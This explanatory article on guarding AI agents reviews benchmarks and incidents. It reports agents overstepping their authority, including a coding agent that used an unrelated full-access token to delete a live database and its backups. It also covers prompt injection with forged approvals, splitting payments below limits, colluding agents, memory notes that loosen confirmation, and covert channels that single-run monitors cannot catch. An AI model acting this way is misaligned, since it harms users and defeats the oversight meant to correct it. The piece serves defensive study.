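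Each task puts one of 14 kinds of pressure on the agent. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings, such as a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper procedure, or someone without authority who makes an extra action sound reasonable. Two of these nine are attacks, in which an attacker plants text containing either an instruction to take a forbidden action or a forged approval for one.

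Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Agents overstepped about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%).

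In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than attacks did (23.5% against 17.6%). Defences that look only for planted instructions would therefore miss much of the problem. Li and Zhao suggest that one reason agents overstep without an attacker is that broad tools are easier to call. A narrow tool usually requires details such as a folder name, while a broad one requires few or none.

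Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This difference does not prove that asking prevents oversteps, because agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. The user was also simulated, with clear, fixed goals, and refused anything outside the contract, whereas real people hesitate, change their minds or approve things by mistake.

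The 19.2% measures how often agents overstepped, not how often they caused harm. More than a third of the oversteps came in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct damage to safety or privacy. The figure is also not a guard's miss rate, because no guard was in place and simple rules would have prevented some of the oversteps. For example, a rule could withhold the posting tool from an agent that only has to read a forum. The researchers may have missed other oversteps, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract and limited runs to about five minutes and 35 turns.

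A model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with its judgments about authority in 97 of 100 runs. One disagreement shows why a rule about authority is hard to write. The user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The reviewer considered the extra details unauthorised, while the model judge considered them harmless context. A guard can enforce either reading, but someone has to choose one before the email is sent.

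### A live database and a valid token

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into mismatched login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage unit that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

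To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string that lets software act on an account. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full authority over the account. With one request, the agent deleted the live volume and the backups stored on it. The next morning, customers whose bookings had vanished arrived at rental offices, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

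Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that its system accepted the deletion request because the token was genuine. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, separates four checks on a request: whether its fields are well formed, whether the objects it names exist, whether this actor may cause this effect, and whether a person has accepted this exact effect. The request passed the first two checks, and it passed the third because the token was overly powerful. Nobody had built the fourth check, so the system did not require a person to accept the deletion.

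Several rules in the firm's guard would not have helped. A cap on deletions would have had to be zero, because a single deletion was enough to cause the harm. A replay check would have caught nothing, since the agent did not repeat a request. PocketOS also had written instructions against destructive commands, but these were part of the text the model read, and no software enforced them.

A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion. Crane says Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, at least for single projects and environments, but that the setup process did not make the choice clear. A token for the staging environment alone should also have protected the live volume. A ban on deleting volumes would also have worked if Railway had enforced it. A guard inside Cursor with a list of forbidden tools might have detected only an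 ordinary command, because the agent sent its request through a general-purpose command line.

The rule "The agent may delete staging volumes but not live ones" is closer to what PocketOS would have wanted. The request contained only the volume's identifier, which does not show whether customers depend on the volume, so a guard would have to look up the identifier in Railway's records to enforce the rule. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a person could easily make the same mistake, so requiring approval would have been reliable only if the approval request showed that the volume was live.

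Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to requests from software. The delay gives people time to reverse a bad decision, though it doesn't prevent one, and it works even if the guard can't identify which volume matters. Delays suit deletions better than payments or emails, which recipients usually expect to arrive immediately.

The UT Austin slides describe an earlier case of the same kind. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a declared freeze on changes. There too, the freeze was stated only in words, and the agent held a working credential for the live system.

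Agents can also be wrong about whether a target is real. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection. It found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

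### When the only difference is intent

A record could have settled the PocketOS case, but a record of the order itself is not enough to identify spoofing, an offence under US commodities law. The U.S. Code (2024) defines spoofing as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader who wants to buy cheaply might place a large order to sell, wait for others to react by lowering their prices, buy from them, and then cancel the sell order. A second trader might place the same sell order intending to trade, then cancel it a moment later because news has changed the market. The two orders can match in price, size, timing and cancellation, but only the first is unlawful, and it is unlawful as soon as the trader places it.

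The same part of the law forbids traders to "violate" bids and offers, for instance by paying more than the lowest price on offer. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed in 2011 to treat this as an offence whatever the trader intended. An exchange's software can enforce such a rule by comparing two prices, but it cannot enforce the spoofing rule that way, because spoofing depends on the trader's intent.

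The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) records the Futures Industry Association's objection that, without a test of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. The CFTC refused to require proof that a trader meant to manipulate the market. Spoofing still requires intent to cancel the order, however, and the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, states that recklessness is not enough even in civil cases. Under the CFTC's 2011 proposal, a cancellation made in good faith was lawful, while a single order could be spoofing. A count of cancelled orders may therefore be evidence of spoofing, but it does not define the offence.

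Courts can still establish intent. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld a trader's conviction for spoofing, finding the evidence sufficient and rejecting his argument that the law invited arbitrary enforcement. But a guard has to decide when the order arrives, while a court decides long afterwards and can hear witnesses. An exchange could require every order to stay open for a minimum time, which would make spoofing riskier but would also stop honest traders from withdrawing orders when prices moved.

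The firm's assistant could similarly email a conference hall to reserve a date that a competitor wants, intending to cancel on the last day that cancellation is free. An honest reservation that the firm later cancels would leave the same trace.

This parallel covers only part of the problem. Deleting a live database does damage whatever the agent was trying to achieve, and most of the cases in Wu and Gong's study and in the authorisation benchmark also depend on the file, the recipient or the user's permission. Where the harm does depend on the agent's purpose, the guard cannot look that purpose up even with more records of the world, so a person or a second model has to estimate it.

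### How far richer rules go

A firm can address many of these examples by writing more exact permissions and giving the guard more data, so that a harmful action counts as a violation. Sentinel does this with company records, and *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does it by tracking who authorised what. AIRGuard converts every tool call into a common form that records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. Each permission specifies who issued it, who holds it, which targets and actions it covers and when it expires. A web page or a retrieved document can inform the agent but can never issue a permission, so the note about "QA testing" could not authorise the deletion of user 7731.

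On a set of 91 attacks hidden in an agent's add-ons and helper files, the guard reduced the success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a different benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76.0% of 50 harmless tasks under the guard, compared with 52.0% and 42.0% under two competing defences. Typed permissions account for only part of these results. Qin and colleagues found permissions alone insufficient because the same kind of action can be safe in one context and risky in another, so they added a risk estimate for sensitive actions and a check for dangerous sequences. The risk estimate can make the guard stricter but cannot grant authority.

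A guard that relies on data about the world misses more violations when that data is incomplete. Wu and Gong deleted random contacts and documents from Sentinel's records, using a version of the test in which complete records gave perfect detection. With 90% of the entries left, Sentinel caught 86.8% of violations on average, and with half of them left it caught 51.6%. Some facts mattered more than others. Removing a single well-connected outside contact lowered detection by 23.3 percentage points. Removing the labels that separate internal from external people and material cut detection to 40.0%, while removing the labels for a document's intended audience cut it only to 90.0%. A firm with incomplete records should therefore first fill in the people and labels that the most rules depend on.

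With one correct label on the salary spreadsheet, the guard could block the email without any information about brochures. The firm could attach the label when somebody creates the file, but the label has to stay with the data. Sentinel recognises confidential figures that a user types into a chat only if the same amounts or percentages appear in a known document, so a reworded or rounded figure could get past it. It also checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an agent from revealing the salaries in its reply to a user.

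Permissions pose a different problem, because a user with a new request has no list of forbidden actions. Zhang and colleagues could write one for their tasks, since they started from cases in which agents had already gone too far. The firm can instead forbid everything the user has not granted. This correctly stops an assistant asked to suggest deletions from deleting anything, but an assistant asked to "sort out the inbox" must also get the user's agreement before it deletes anything, and such vague requests are common.

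Each gap in the permissions then leaves the user with either a question to answer or an unfinished task. Wu and Gong warn that people who receive many confirmation requests start approving them without thinking. A question also helps little when the user doesn't know the deciding fact. The marketing manager would have said yes if asked whether to send the whole brochure folder to the printer.

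## Harm that builds up below every limit

Suppose the firm replaces its $5,000 ceiling on single payments with an approval threshold, so that the finance manager must approve payments of $5,000 or more. The assistant then sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. None of them needs approval, and their total of $24,000 is under the $25,000 daily limit, so the guard allows all five. It would have held a single transfer of $24,000 for approval. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses five such transfers as an example of fraud that nobody can recognise from any one payment.

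Harm can build up below a limit in three ways. Someone can split one act into parts, as in this case. One agent can do a little harm at a time over weeks or months, perhaps without any plan. Or many agents can each take one permitted action at the same moment. A running total helps against all three, as long as it covers the right actions and the harm can be measured in a unit that software can add up.

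### Splitting one payment

The firm can apply its approval threshold to a running total for each recipient. The first transfer of $4,800 then passes, but the second would bring the total to $9,600, so the guard holds it until the finance manager approves it.

Marín and Chaudhary propose a looser rule, which flags three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the threshold but together reach it. Their system applies the rule to an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. A guard that applied the same rule to one transfer at a time would release $9,600 before the third transfer triggered the rule. Marín and Chaudhary argue for their rules but do not test them.

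Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. An agent had a limit of 500 a day and tried to exceed it with a series of small transfers. Their guard keeps a running total for the day and blocks the transfer that would take it past 500. In some runs the agent tried to raise the limit instead, but a second rule allows only accounts with higher privileges to do that. The guard was 100% accurate with all five models that produced valid runs. A guard that checked each request alone was 50% accurate with four of them. The scenarios were few and simple, and the perfect score follows from the arithmetic, but the test shows that current models will split a payment when told to get around a limit.

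One gap in a running total is that it covers only a limited period. A cap over any 24 hours stops the rush of payments around midnight described earlier, but the allowance returns when the period ends. An agent that stays just below a limit of B per period can move almost nB in n periods. If the firm's threshold applies to each recipient's monthly total, for example, the assistant can send $4,800 a month to one account, or $57,600 a year, without ever needing approval. Applying the same threshold to a yearly total would catch this in the second month, but it would also require approval for a stationery supplier that bills $500 a month, starting with the October invoice.

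A per-recipient limit also misses the five transfers if the assistant sends them to five accounts that one person controls, because each account's total stays at $4,800. A firm-wide limit counts all five, but it also counts the firm's legitimate payments, so the firm has to set it high enough for a normal day's business. To add up only the payments to that person, the guard would need data on who owns the accounts, which a payment request does not contain.

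### Structuring in US law

People split transactions long before software agents did, and US law calls this structuring. Banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, and it is a crime to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits (Federal Criminal Defense Advocates, *31 U.S. Code § 5324*). The statute covers anyone who causes a bank not to file a required report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules (govinfo, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*).

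The offence therefore depends on purpose, as spoofing does. A café can legally deposit $9,000 of takings every Friday, but it is a crime to make the same deposits to keep the bank from reporting them. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists a penalty of up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person also breaks another law or takes part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The money does not have to come from crime, since breaking another law only raises the maximum sentence. The $100,000 figure is a running total, but courts use it to set the punishment after a prosecutor has proved the purpose.

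A guard can add up a series of payments but can't tell what they were for. Knowing the purpose matters less to the firm than to a prosecutor, because the firm is only asking for approval, not punishing anyone. If the second $4,800 transfer is innocent, the finance manager approves it and the firm loses a few minutes. The firm can therefore require approval for every series of payments that looks like structuring, as long as there are few enough for the manager to read each request properly.

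### Many agents at once

A running total works only if every agent that spends the owner's money adds to it. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated what happens when each agent has a separate guard instead. The simulated company has 50 purchasing agents, one for each product line. No order may exceed $50,000, and each agent's order rate is limited. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure (order value it could not get back) in a trading day.

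The agents are simple random processes, not language models. At each of 1,000 time steps, each agent proposes an order with a probability of 0.0005, and the median order is worth about $15,000. When a supplier's price alert gives every agent a reason to buy immediately, the probability rises to 0.05 for 50 steps. Together, the agents make an average of about 24 proposals in the ordinary steps and 125 in the 50-step burst. The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so a typical order creates an exposure of about $3,750.

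In all 300 runs of Mohammadi's simulation, the separate guards approved every order and the company exceeded its tolerance, by a factor of 2.4 on average. No agent had coordinated with another or broken a rule. The separate guards were safe with ten agents, but exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000.

The growth is partly built into the test, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while twenty times as many agents produced twenty times the exposure. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses than one with 50. But it would have to set a limit on the total, and separate guards could enforce that only if the company lowered each agent's limit to its share. This would block an agent with a large, sensible order even when the others had left their shares unused.

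### A shared ledger

Mohammadi's alternative is a shared ledger, which charges every agent's orders to common accounts. Each order counts against three budgets: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's. The procedure for a proposed order is as follows:

1. A pricing service that the agent cannot influence sets a charge, c, for the order.
2. The guard checks that reserved + committed + c ≤ B in each of the three accounts, where B is that account's budget.
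3. If the order would take any account over its budget, the guard refuses it and leaves all the balances unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the guard reserves c in all three accounts and lets the order proceed.

The test in step 2 is almost the same as Schrock's, and the guard must likewise test and reserve in one indivisible operation. The new features are a single balance that covers many agents and a charge that depends on how much of the loss would be permanent. A signed long-term contract should use up far more of the budget than a cancelled draft with the same face value.

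In the simulation, the charge is 52% of an order's value, because 95% of orders lose no more than that. A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, and 32 such orders nearly exhaust it. The average loss is 25% of an order's value, so the expected loss from a full ledger is about 0.48 of the budget (0.25/0.52). Exposure in the simulation also averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size, and no run exceeded the tolerance. With 300 runs, this puts the true failure rate below 1.3% at 95% confidence.

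The ledger also limits the gain from splitting a transfer. In one set of runs, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces that each passed the separate guards, so the full amount went through and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared ledger let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the charges on the pieces add up to the charge on the whole. A further rule, which limited each agent to 5% of the budget, reduced the amount to $200,000 against 40 colluding agents. That is still a large theft. A ledger caps the loss from such an attack, but preventing any loss requires another check.

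Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were reported to it instantly, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a 50-step delay, exposure ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with the separate guards alone. The burst lasts only 50 steps, so the agents have placed most of the orders by the time the breaker acts on its first reports.

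The ledger may refuse orders the company wants, including some in the burst. With the budget equal to the tolerance, it allowed all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Once the agents have used up the budget, routine orders also have to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 further orders per period restored 93% of the activity after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded as approved. Separate budgets for each workflow also helped. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed 48% of its orders with a single shared budget and 89% when the misbehaving workflow could use at most 60% of the budget.

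Attacks spread over longer periods were hard to stop here too. When an attacker spread transfers over three periods, a budget that reset each period let 72% of the money through. Mohammadi also tried a single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either halted ordinary work or made no difference.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. Its ability to keep losses within the budget depends on the charges being accurate, and Mohammadi changed the simulation to test what happens when they are not.

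| Change to the simulation | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Every charge is half of what it should be | 32% |
| The alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |

Charges that are too high also do damage, but the company notices. At four times the correct charge, the ledger let through only 5% of the value agents proposed. Charges that are too low produce no refusals and no warning, so it is safer to set them too high. Mohammadi proposes that the guard identify each action's type from the tool and service it calls, never from the agent's description, and charge an unrecognised action at the highest rate that might apply.

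The fall in recovery is harder to deal with, because each charge was reasonable when the company set it. The charges assume that losses on different orders are independent. But if 50 agents buy the same overpriced goods on the same afternoon, they may all have trouble reselling them for the same reason. At 25% recovery, the average order loses 75% of its value while the ledger charges 52%. If the charges for such orders total $250,000, the company can expect to lose about $360,000.

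Raising the charges during the burst solves this only if the guard detects the burst almost immediately. With a five-step delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a ten-step delay was no better than having no detector. The guard could instead use the higher charges at all times, but it would then refuse many more ordinary orders.

All of this depends on agents reacting to the same event in the same way. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When a shared document contained an attacker's instruction, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it took the same outside action, even though they were working on different tasks. This is good evidence that agents respond alike to the same cue. However, the analysis didn't measure how often a real company's agents receive the same cue within minutes of each other, and the loss figures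 come only from the simulation.

### Disclosure that adds up

Money is easy to add up. Mohammadi's design would allow separate balances for lost data or interrupted service, which can't be converted to dollars, but the simulation did not test them. Private information is even harder to total, because its sensitivity depends on what the recipient already knows. A user might let an assistant tell a client when she is free on Tuesday. Each further answer about her calendar is just as harmless on its own, but after enough of them the client knows her schedule for the whole week.

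In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues tested a calendar task in which the user had consented to only a limited total amount of disclosure. The agent, Qwen3-30B, ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions. With no guard, it exceeded that limit in 22 runs, although every action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 runs, a difference easily explained by chance. It never exceeded the limit with a guard that kept a running total of disclosure and blocked any action that would go over it.

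The zero is expected, because the guard enforces the same limit that defines a failure. Pandey and colleagues treat it as a sign that the guard works as designed. The purpose check's failure is more useful to know about. Every disclosure served the task, so a check that considered the meaning of each action separately had no grounds for blocking any of them. Adding judgement to a guard therefore does not help with accumulation unless the judgement also covers earlier actions.

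The running total blocked none of 120 harmless runs, though the true rate of wrongful blocks could be as high as 4.9% for each of the two kinds of harmless run. A second model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. A running total also requires somebody to decide in advance what counts as one unit of disclosure and how many units the user has agreed to. Time slots are an obvious unit for a calendar, but a conversation about a colleague's health has no equivalent. A running total also doesn't help with the separate problem of leaks that show only when somebody compares several runs.

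### Steps that combine instead of adding up

A running total works only if the harmful actions are of the same kind, and often they are not. An agent might open a file of passwords to find a setting, compress the folder containing it to save space, and upload the archive to a colleague's server. Each step can be reasonable by itself, and the three have no common quantity to add up.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with coding agents. The researchers gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated copies of realistic software projects. Some projects contained planted instructions, some offered a dangerous shortcut alongside a safe method, and some contained warnings that made an ordinary request unsafe. The researchers then examined the commands each agent had run and the state of the project afterwards.

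On average, 21.0% of runs involved harm from a sequence of steps that each looked harmless, excluding runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused without good reason. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 5.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, at 37.6%. It was 32.9% on tasks about unauthorised access and 28.1% on tasks about leaked information, but only 8.1% on tasks about destroyed files. Destroying files usually takes one command, whereas leaking information requires an agent to obtain it and then send it somewhere.

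Hu and colleagues built every task around a hazard, so 21.0% is not an estimate for everyday programming. It is also not the share of harm that a guard with good rules would miss, because some of the sequences were simple enough for fixed code to recognise, such as reading sensitive data and then sending it out. A guard that recorded the first step could block the second. The researchers relied on a language model to judge the other sequences.

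Fixed checks identified 69.8% of the 6,015 harmful runs, and only that model identified the other 30.2%, which included bad advice and context-dependent harm as well as combined steps. Human reviewers agreed with 350 of 360 labels in a sample of the model's decisions, but they were checking the overall outcome of each run, such as whether it was harmful and whether the agent finished the task. The label for combined steps has had less scrutiny, so the 21.0% is less certain.

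### Permissions that loosen over time

The slowest harm may build for weeks before the assistant takes any harmful action. Many personal assistants keep notes about their user and read them at the start of each session. If a user says "just send it, you don't need to ask" about one email, the assistant may record this as a general preference and later send a contract without asking.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday 24-turn conversations between a user and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and examined how the assistant's stored notes changed. They scored each change for whether it weakened the need for confirmation, widened the use of tools or let the assistant act more independently. Across four models, average scores ranged from 3.90 to 6.66 for ordinary conversations and from 3.66 to 7.06 for conversations that also contained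 a planted instruction, so an attacker added little to the effect of ordinary use.

The score measures what the assistant wrote in its notes, not whether it would later act on them. A language model wrote the conversations, although tests based on real users' conversations gave similar results. For a guard with fixed rules, the finding matters mainly where the rules leave something to the assistant's discretion. Whatever it writes in its notes, the firm's assistant still needs approval for payments over $5,000, but it can gradually stop asking about emails because the rules allow up to 100 a day without approval.

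To fix this, Xu and colleagues had another model review each change to the notes and undo the dangerous ones. This brought the scores close to zero, but the reviewing model also undid many harmless changes. A simpler precaution would be to store permissions outside the notes, where only the user can change them.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to add up harm that has no unit of measurement. They studied conversations in which every turn scores below the threshold for blocking but the session as a whole breaks a policy. After each turn, their simplest method takes a weighted average of three numbers: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information has come up, and how much the model's refusal rate has fallen.

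The average ranked a harmful session above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. On conversations written by people, a small model trained on the sequence of turns scored 91.9%, and Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model that reads the whole transcript, scored 99.7%. The harmful and harmless conversations in that last test came from different collections, so a model could have told some of them apart by style. Even so, the gap suggests that where harm has no natural unit, reading the whole history works much better than inventing a unit.

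### Why slow drift takes so long to detect

An agent's behaviour can also shift too slightly to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose the firm's invoices vary around the expected price with a standard deviation of s = $200, for innocent reasons such as delivery charges. The assistant then starts to accept invoices that are on average d = $20 too high. No single invoice looks suspicious, and a cap on total payments doesn't catch the excess because it is small compared with the legitimate amounts.

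The guard can look for the drift with a cumulative-sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control. Let x be the difference between an invoice and its expected price. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the logarithm of how much likelier x is with the drift than without it is

(d/s²)(x − d/2)

The guard adds up these scores, returns the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. With the drift, x averages d, so the sum rises by an average of d²/2s² per invoice. Without it, x averages zero and the scores average −d²/2s², so the sum keeps falling back to zero. It can still climb by chance, but the probability that a given climb reaches h is at most e^(−h). To keep false alarms about g invoices apart, the guard therefore needs a threshold of about ln(g). Dividing the threshold by the rate at which evidence accumulates gives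 the delay:

delay ≈ ln(g) / (d²/2s²)

If g is one million, ln(g) is about 13.8. A drift of one standard deviation, or $200 per invoice, adds 0.5 to the sum each time, so the guard detects it after about 28 invoices, when the firm has lost about $5,500. A drift of a tenth of a standard deviation, or $20, adds only 0.005, so detection takes about 2,760 invoices and the firm loses about $55,000. Making the drift ten times smaller makes the delay a hundred times longer, so the firm loses ten times as much.

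Accepting more false alarms does little to speed up detection. If the firm handles 20 invoices a day, one false alarm per million invoices is one every 137 years, which is stricter than it needs. Allowing one per thousand invoices, or one every 50 days, produces a thousand times as many false alarms but only halves the delay in detecting the $20 drift, to about 1,380 invoices.

Real guards will usually do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that the size of the drift is known, that the invoices vary independently, and that the expected price is right. If a guard keeps updating the expected price from recent invoices, a slow drift will move the expected price too. Marín and Chaudhary's system compares an agent's recent behaviour with a reference record and sets its alarms to a total false-alarm rate of 1%. For tool calls, it uses the last 200, which suits sudden changes but is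 likely to miss a drift that only becomes visible over thousands of calls.

An alarm also does not identify the cause. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when people slowly come to depend on a chatbot, the cause is hard to identify because there is no single event to investigate and other parts of their lives change at the same time. The firm has a milder version of this problem, since prices may be rising because its suppliers' costs are rising.

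Reducing the noise would shorten the delay, which depends on the square of the noise. If the guard compares each invoice with a price list agreed with the supplier, including delivery, the unexplained variation might fall from $200 to $20. The guard would then detect the $20 drift after about 28 invoices, by which point the firm would have lost about $550.

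## Information hidden in permitted choices

A running total can count dollars or calendar slots, but it can't detect a secret that isn't in the message. For example, the assistant could signal that the firm is short of cash by choosing when to send a routine email. Computer scientists have studied such leaks since the 1970s.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Suppose a firm runs its accounts through a tax program. Access controls can stop the program from saving a copy for its owner or sending the owner a message. But the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could make the exact amount depend on what it found in the accounts. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could limit this leak to a few bits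 or tens of bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Removing the leak altogether would take much stronger measures. The firm would also be unlikely to notice the leak, because leaks generally leave no sign, whereas a tax error leaves wrong figures as evidence.

Lampson used "covert channel" for a path "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. He classed the bill separately, as a legitimate channel. Work on AI agents now uses "covert channel" more widely, for any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, including a choice among permitted options. The related term steganography means hiding one message inside another that looks innocent, so that an observer doesn't suspect the hidden one exists.

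### How much a choice can carry

The capacity of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry each time somebody uses it. If the rules leave the assistant k options and it may pick any of them, its choice can carry up to

log₂(k) bits

A choice among eight options can carry 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that n uses of a channel with capacity C carry at most nC bits. At 3 bits per message, a 300-bit record therefore needs at least 100 messages.

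That gives the firm little protection. Three hundred bits can encode the monthly pay of 21 employees to the nearest dollar, provided nobody earns more than $16,383 a month. The assistant may send 100 emails a day without approval, so it could leak the whole list in one day, and the guard would record 100 permitted emails.

The figure is an upper limit because the assistant may not be free to use every option equally often, and a choice already determined by the task carries no information. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proves that a choice carries the full amount if two colluding agents can use all the valid options equally often, the receiver almost never misreads one, and no fixed rule determines the choice. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) is among the papers that have found that agents built on language models can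 communicate covertly.

### Same free slots, different offers

*Local Allow, Global Deny*, by Pandey and colleagues, centers on a scheduling assistant that shows why a guard has trouble with such leaks. A user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week. The assistant is allowed to tell others when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot in her calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, her free and busy slots are the same, but that busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

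Both slots are free in both runs, so both offers are permitted. Neither mentions the interview, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer it from the offer. The researchers reproduced the case in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, with a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose, the origin of data and the user's consent. The guard allowed all three of the assistant's steps in both runs. The different offers could come from a harmless way of breaking ties, a deliberate signal or an attacker's planted instruction, and the guard could not tell which.

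The rule that the assistant breaks is a form of noninterference. In the strict version, secret inputs must have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. A scheduling assistant cannot meet that standard, because the times it offers have to depend on a private calendar. Pandey and colleagues therefore let the output depend on an authorised part of the secret data. For any two runs t and t′ that the agent might produce, the rule requires that

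low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and any other input that is not sensitive, and hi is the sensitive information the agent can read. D selects the part of hi that the agent may reveal, here whether each slot is free. The agent's output is obs, and α keeps only the features of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. If two runs have the same non-sensitive input and the same information that the agent may reveal, their outputs must match on those features. The two scheduling runs break this rule because they have the same task and the same free slots but different offers.

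Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call rules of this kind hyperproperties in their paper *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule applies to each trace separately, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system obeys it if the set of all the system's possible traces is one of those sets. Their second example is a service contract that limits the mean response time over all runs to one second, so whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. The scheduling rule is a comparatively simple hyperproperty because two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation.

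### Why a guard that sees one run misses the leak

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of the scheduling rule. For any run t, there is a possible agent that always produces exactly t. This agent complies with the rule because the offer in t can only be compared with itself. An alarm on t would therefore be false, so the monitor must let t pass. The same reasoning applies to every run, including both runs of a pair that leaks information.

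The proof does not depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more capable model or a more detailed record of the run would make no difference.

The theorem defines false alarms broadly. Suppose the assistant writes in an email that the user is busy because of a confidential interview. This run complies when taken alone, because an agent might write the same sentence every week regardless of what is on the calendar. Blocking the email would therefore count as a false alarm under the theorem, even though the user would be glad of it. A separate rule against giving reasons would stop that email. The theorem matters in practice when an honest assistant might also send the same message.

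A guard can also catch every violation by blocking all offers once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. It then blocks the honest offers too. Between these extremes, Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how accurate a monitor of single runs can be. Let P₀ be the probabilities with which an honest agent produces each possible run, and P₁ the same for a leaking agent. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of runs. It is 0 if the two agents produce the same runs equally often and 1 if their runs never overlap. A monitor amounts to a set of runs that it lets through, so the gap between how often it passes honest runs and how often it passes leaking ones cannot exceed TV. Xu's limit can be written as

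miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − TV

If TV is 0, a guard that blocks no honest runs misses every leak, and one that blocks 30% of honest runs still misses at least 70% of leaks. If TV is 0.4, a guard could catch up to 40% of leaks without blocking any honest run.

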